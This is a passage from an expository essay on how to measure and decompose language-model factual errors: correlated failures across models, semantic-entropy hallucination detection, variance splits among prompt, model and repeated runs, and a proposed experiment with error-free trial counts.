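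Chen (2026) derives a general limit from this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* If all the models are wrong on a share β of the questions, no system that selects one of their answers can have an accuracy above 1 − β. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, which is more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the overlap in errors between pairs of models. Faulty reference answers could account for some of the 17, and with so few problems, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On GPQA Diamond without multiple-choice options, all the models were wrong on 12.7% of the questions.

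Systems usually fall well short of this limit because they can't tell which model to trust. On one set of hard questions, the best of 15 models scored 85%, and choosing a model with the right answer for each question, whenever there was one, would have scored 97%. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing a model on an easier set, and none captured more than 9% of the possible gain. One method asked GPT-5 mini to choose, and it picked the same model for every question.

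Using models from different families, such as one from Meta and one from Alibaba, helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

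p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this rate would be 2.9%, and with a correlation of 0.26, it would be 2.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and between families when they used simple classifiers to read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activity. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With a second type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for models from different families. Choosing more accurate models would therefore often help more than choosing unrelated ones. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's finding that nine leading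 models used as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

### Using disagreement to detect errors

Repeated answers can also show when to distrust a model, without a vote to choose the answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. Their method samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so "12 March" and "the twelfth of March" go in one group. A second model decides whether two answers belong together by checking whether each implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

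−Σ (share of answers in a group) × ln(share of answers in that group)

If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is zero. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so their entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. The method would therefore have flagged them as unreliable. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens.

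The method looks for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. It can't detect an error that a model repeats every time, as Farquhar points out in *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* (Communications of the ACM). In the 70/30 example, the entropy is 0.61 whichever answer is true. If the model gives the same false answer on every run, the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe.

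Errors that recur across samples are common enough to matter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one set of questions were identical in all ten runs. It proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, so that more of its errors show up as disagreement between samples.

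Other researchers combine semantic entropy with further signals. *BEACON* (2026) describes a detector with 31 of them, including whether the model's reasoning stays consistent and whether its answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased. On its developers' own benchmark, the detector gave a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer 82% of the time. The figure was 60% for semantic entropy alone and would be 50% for guessing.

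Asking about the opposite claim can expose some errors that repetition can't. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model separately judges the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger. If the model accepts both, one of its answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. In their tests of models' direct answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. It missed cases where a model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because those answers were consistent with each other.

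## Separating the effects of prompt, model and chance

Asking one model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary by chance, but not whether changing the prompt or the model would matter more. To compare all three effects, researchers have to vary the prompt and the model in one experiment and repeat each combination. Haase and colleagues, who described the "prompt-as-design" assumption, did this for a creative task. They gave 12 models the same 10 prompts and ran each combination 100 times, for 12,000 responses in all.

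### Ten prompts about a plastic bottle

Every prompt asked for original uses for a plastic bottle. One was a plain baseline. Five used popular techniques: an example of a good idea, a list of areas to explore, a warning against generic ideas, a request for step-by-step thinking, and a persona ("You are the most creative person on the planet"). The other four changed the baseline slightly by paraphrasing it, adding a formatting rule, reordering the information or adding typing errors. Software scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged these scores for each response and also counted the ideas.

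Their statistical model treats the score of each response as a sum of five terms:

score = μ + α(model) + β(prompt) + γ(model and prompt) + ε(run)

The first term, μ, is the average of all the scores, about 3.62 for originality. The term α is the difference between a model's average and μ. Grok 4.1 averaged 3.72, so its α is about 0.10. The term β is the same difference for a prompt. The persona prompt averaged 3.89 across all the models, so its β is about 0.27.

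If models and prompts acted separately, Grok would score 3.62 + 0.10 + 0.27 = 3.99 with the persona. It averaged 4.39, and the extra 0.40 is the interaction, γ. The interaction is positive when a prompt suits a particular model unusually well and negative when the prompt suits the model badly. For Qwen 3 235B with the same persona, γ is about −0.29. The last term, ε, is the difference between a single run's score and the average for that model and prompt. A run of Grok with the persona that scored 4.50 would have an ε of 0.11.

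Haase and colleagues estimated how widely each term varies and divided its variance by the total.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

The prompt affected originality almost as much as the model did, which partly supports the prompt-as-design assumption. It had little effect on the number of ideas, though none of the prompts asked for more ideas. Chance had a large effect on that number. With the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 produced an average of 216 ideas per run, with a standard deviation of 132, so a single run would have been a poor guide to its usual output.

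The "model" share in the table includes the effects of differences in temperature and hidden instructions, because the researchers used each company's default settings. The share for repeated runs could include the effects of changes on the companies' servers as well as random sampling.

### Why other prompts would give other shares

Three prompts account for most of the prompt effect on originality. The list of areas to explore, the warning against generic ideas and the persona averaged between 3.81 and 3.89, compared with 3.49 for the baseline. The four minor changes averaged between 3.48 and 3.63. The published averages imply that if the experiment had included only the baseline and these four, the prompt's share would have been about 10% and the model's about 67%.

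The choice of models matters too. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.06, well above the other 11, and leaving it out would roughly halve the variance between models. The 36% figure therefore describes these 10 prompts and 12 models, and different prompts or models could raise or lower it.

The study by Haase and colleagues also provides little evidence about factual errors. Asking for unusual ideas specifies what kind of response will score well, but asking for a person's true birthday, however insistently, doesn't specify which date is true. An original idea can also be impractical or rest on a false belief about plastic without losing points. Haase and colleagues chose a creative task because responses to it vary widely, and they caution that the shares of variance may be different for programming or mathematics. They also used only one object, so their formula has no term for differences between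 questions, which are often the largest source of variance in factual tests.

### Shares in tests with right answers

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used a similar formula with added terms for the question and the temperature. In one test, three models answered 200 MMLU questions with four prompts and three temperatures, eight times for each combination. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance, while everything involving the prompt accounted for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts.

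Romanou and colleagues attributed over half the variance on MMLU to wording, but their percentages refer to individual answers, whereas Messing's refer to uncertainty about the average score. Gains and losses from a new wording mostly cancel out in an average, so Messing's calculation divides the variance from combinations of question and prompt by 800, the number of such combinations in the test. The 2.7% is therefore compatible with many answers changing when the prompt does.

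One scoring decision could have reversed Messing's result. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the length limit cut off many replies. Messing excluded this prompt, but counting its unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share attributed to differences between prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

The same paper shows why adding questions can't make up for testing only one prompt. Messing used models to judge pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on, and calculated 95% confidence intervals in the usual way, from one judge and one prompt. Such intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but with 2,000 pairs they did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed each interval around the average for that one judge and prompt rather than the average across all judges and prompts.

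The share of variance attributed to repeated runs needs the same care. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which tests reasoning, differences between complete runs of a test explained only about 1% of the variance. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, including changes in individual answers from one run to the next. The main source of variance can also differ between models. For one very small model in *Measured or Real?* (2026), the number of examples in the prompt explained 73% of the variation in accuracy across 32 test setups, but other factors dominated for other models.

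### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Variance shows how much answers or scores differ, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a formula that counts both kinds of error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance measures how far individual answers are from that average. The researchers wanted to know whether future AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but the formula also applies to factual questions.

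In one version of the calculation, (1, 0) represents answer A and (0, 1) represents answer B. The model from the 70/30 example has an average answer of (0.7, 0.3). If A is correct, each wrong answer has an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2, and the average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. The variance is the remaining 0.42.

| | Share of runs that are wrong | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
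|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| B is true | 70% | 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 30% |
| B is true, temperature zero | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

The variance is the same in the first two rows, although the model is wrong more than twice as often in the second. In the third row the variance is zero and every answer is wrong. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, give the practical example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020, which might repeat the same outdated answer for every wording of a question about 2023. They deliberately measure consistency without checking whether answers are true, so a good score is no evidence of accuracy.

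Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

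The researchers also averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each GPQA question. Averaging eight answers cut the variance to about an eighth and left the bias unchanged. In the second row of the table, averaging any number of runs would still leave an error of 0.98.

*Too Consistent to Detect* reports a different effect of model size on recalled facts. As Qwen and Llama models grew, errors on science and trivia questions that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors that recurred in every sample stayed about as common or increased slightly. These models didn't reason at length, which may explain the difference from Hägele's results on hard questions. If the pattern extends to larger models, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of their factual errors.

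Hägele's figures do not separate the effect of chance from the effect of the prompt. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten sets of example questions with three runs each, so the variance includes any effect of changing the examples.

### The closest existing experiment

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of wording from chance on questions with right answers. They put about 400 questions to GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and two small open models. The questions were factual ones from SimpleQA, tests of common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each model answered seven wordings of every question, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new wordings, and other models checked that they had the same meaning. People agreed with these checks on about 97% of the pairs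 they examined.

If wording had no effect, two answers to the same question would be equally likely to get different marks whether their prompts were worded the same way or differently. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, marks differed more often when the wording differed. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of the questions right under any wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the marks differed in 6.6% of pairs of answers with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. The chance that two marks differ is twice their variance, so about 6.6/17.2, or 38%, of the variance within a question came from chance, and the other 62% came from wording.

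Faghih and colleagues also compared five answers to one wording of a question with one answer to each of five wordings. With different wordings, the chance that at least one answer was right was 1 to 10 percentage points higher, and the chance that all five were right was up to 11 points lower. A pass^k score from a single prompt therefore overstates how reliable a model will be for people who phrase questions in their own way.

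In a separate part of the study, the researchers used GEPA and a second optimiser to tune prompts for five models. The table gives the average results.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right in every wording before | Right in every wording after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.0% | 56.7% | 19.2% | 28.3% |
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 89.6% | 60.0% | 57.0% |

Optimisation improved performance on questions about common misconceptions but slightly reduced it on mathematics. Even after optimisation, the models gave a wrong answer to at least one wording of more than 70% of the TruthfulQA questions.

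This study comes close to testing the dispute over prompting, but the researchers marked answers only as right or wrong, without counting abstentions separately. They also didn't run the optimised prompts repeatedly, and nobody knows how often the facts behind the questions appeared in the models' training data.

### A proposed experiment

An experiment that could decide more of the dispute would combine the strengths of these studies. The numbers below are one workable choice.

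1. **Questions.** Researchers write 3,800 new factual questions with short answers, some about well-known facts and some about obscure ones. They set aside 500 for tuning prompts, 300 for measuring the effects of wording and chance, and 3,000 for a final test. The models get no documents or search tools.
2. **Instructions.** Each model gets four: a plain request, a request to say "I don't know" when unsure, one written by an experienced person and one from an optimiser. The person and the optimiser see only the 500 tuning questions, aim for a score that penalises wrong answers, and work within a fixed budget. Nobody changes the instructions after that.
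3. **Wordings.** People write ten versions of each of the 300 questions, and others check that every version has the same answer. This avoids the standardised language that a model might produce.
4. **Models and runs.** Six models from different developers answer each combination ten times at their default settings. The runs take place in random order over the same few days, so that an update to a model can't favour one prompt. This produces 300 × 10 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 720,000 answers.
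5. **Grading.** Two judge models compare the meaning of each answer with the reference, without seeing the instruction. They mark it right, wrong, abstained or unreadable. People settle disagreements and check a sample of the rest.

The separate category for unreadable answers would prevent a formatting failure from looking like a factual error, as in Messing's fifth prompt.

With commercial models, researchers still couldn't tell whether a persistent error occurred because the model had never learned the fact or because it had learned the fact but failed to give it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that even with full access to modern training data, estimating how often a fact appears in it is hard. The experiment therefore also needs a small model trained on invented facts.

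*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a suitable method, which uses biographies of imaginary people. No fact about a person follows from any other, so the model can't work out a missing one. Researchers also control how often each fact appears. Earlier work found that small models trained on such biographies store and use knowledge in much the same way as large ones.

Besides running the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns trained four small models further on 10,000 invented biographies, varying the share of facts that appeared only once from 15.5% to 99.8%. As in the simulations, they found fewer hallucinations when this share was low. They measured errors in completing a sentence such as "[Name]'s birthday is" separately from errors in biographies that the models wrote freely, because a model can do well at one task and badly at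 the other. They did not test whether different instructions would reduce either kind of error.

The new experiment would add that test. Some facts would appear 1,000 times in the training text, others 100 times, 10 times, once or never. Researchers would then know the singleton rate, which Kalai and colleagues use to estimate how much the training text leaves out. They would first test the base model, then train it to answer questions and to abstain, using examples about other imaginary people. Finally, they would give it the same kinds of instructions and rewordings as the commercial models. One extra condition would state the missing fact in the prompt. If the model then answered correctly, its earlier failure must have come from missing information, not from misunderstanding the question.

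### What each position predicts

For birthdays that never appear in the training text, both sides should expect the small model to name the right date only about once in 365 attempts. If any instruction did much better, the researchers should suspect that the answers had leaked into the training text. The two sides make different predictions about the other results.

| | Defenders of prompting | Sceptics |
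|---|---|---|
| Facts the small model saw many times | The best instruction produces the right answer on every run and in every wording | Some wrong answers persist under every instruction |
| Facts it never saw | It abstains, without declining questions it could answer | It still states falsehoods, or abstains on many questions it could answer |
| Commercial models on new questions | The best instruction removes nearly all errors | Many errors remain, and most of them recur on every run |

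The strong case for prompting would fail if the best instructions still left recurring errors about facts that the small model had seen 1,000 times and could state correctly in some wordings. It would also fail if errors disappeared only because the models stopped answering questions they had previously got right.

Defenders of prompting could always reply that a better prompt exists but nobody has found it. No finite search can rule this out, so both sides would have to agree beforehand on how long to search and who should do it. A failed search would then refute the claim that skilled people or current optimisers can find such a prompt, but it would not show that none exists.

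The sceptics' claim that no wording can remove every error is easier to test. A single instruction that reliably produced right answers to new questions would be strong evidence against it. An instruction that instead made models abstain whenever they would have been wrong, while keeping nearly all their right answers, would refute the claim for hallucinations but not for reliability.

Neither outcome would refute Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which allows an assistant to avoid hallucination by abstaining. Their theory predicts that the base model, if calibrated in their sense, should get birthdays wrong at nearly the singleton rate or more. A much lower rate would mean that training had broken one of the theorem's assumptions, for example by producing a poorly calibrated model.

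### An invented example of the results

Suppose one model gets the plain instruction and answers four questions. Each question has two wordings, and the model answers each wording ten times. The table shows how many of the ten answers are right, using invented numbers.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Question 4 | 10 | 0 |

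The model is right on 44 of 80 runs, or 55%. If each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. It has three parts:

- **Between questions:** the shares right are 100%, 0%, 70% and 50%. Their variance is (0.45² + 0.55² + 0.15² + 0.05²) / 4 = 0.1325, which is 54% of the total.
- **Between wordings:** only Question 4 contributes. Its variance is 0.25, and averaging over the four questions gives 0.0625, or 25%.
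- **Between runs:** only Question 3 contributes. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and averaging gives 0.0525, or 21%.

The model gets question 2 wrong every time, which accounts for 20 of its 36 wrong answers but adds nothing to the variance between wordings or runs. If it had always answered the question correctly, accuracy would have been 80% and those two variances would not have changed. The results therefore have to include the number of questions a model always gets wrong as well as the shares of variance.

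Now suppose the optimised instruction makes the model answer Questions 3 and 4 correctly on all 20 runs and has no effect on Question 2. Accuracy rises to 75%, and the variance between wordings and runs falls to zero, so all the remaining errors are systematic. If the instruction also made the model abstain on Question 2, the model would give no wrong answers but would leave one question in four unanswered.

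### How many error-free trials are enough

Even a prompt that produced no errors in a long test could still have a small error rate. If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)^n. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers need enough trials for this chance to fall to 5% when e is exactly 0.1%:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

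| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

About 3,000 trials without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%. If there is one error, about 4,700 trials are needed. Abstentions can count as error-free in a test for hallucinations, but not in a test of reliability, which requires a correct answer every time.

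The trials also have to be independent, so the final test asks 3,000 different questions once each, in a single wording. Asking 300 questions ten times each would also give 3,000 answers, but if the model's errors were systematic, the repeats would add almost no information. If a model always failed 1% of questions, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. From a perfect result on 300 questions, researchers could therefore conclude only that the share of such questions is below about 1%, however often they repeated each one.

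Researchers also have to choose one instruction for each model before the final test. If they tried 20 instructions that each had a true error rate of 0.1%, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, so on average one would pass. Testing six models creates a milder version of the same problem, so the 95% confidence applies to each model separately. People would have to check every apparent error, since one faulty reference answer could make a model fail even if it made no errors.

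Most failures would show up long before the 3,000th question. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of attempts in *Humanity's First Exam*. At that rate, the first error would come after about 45 questions on average.
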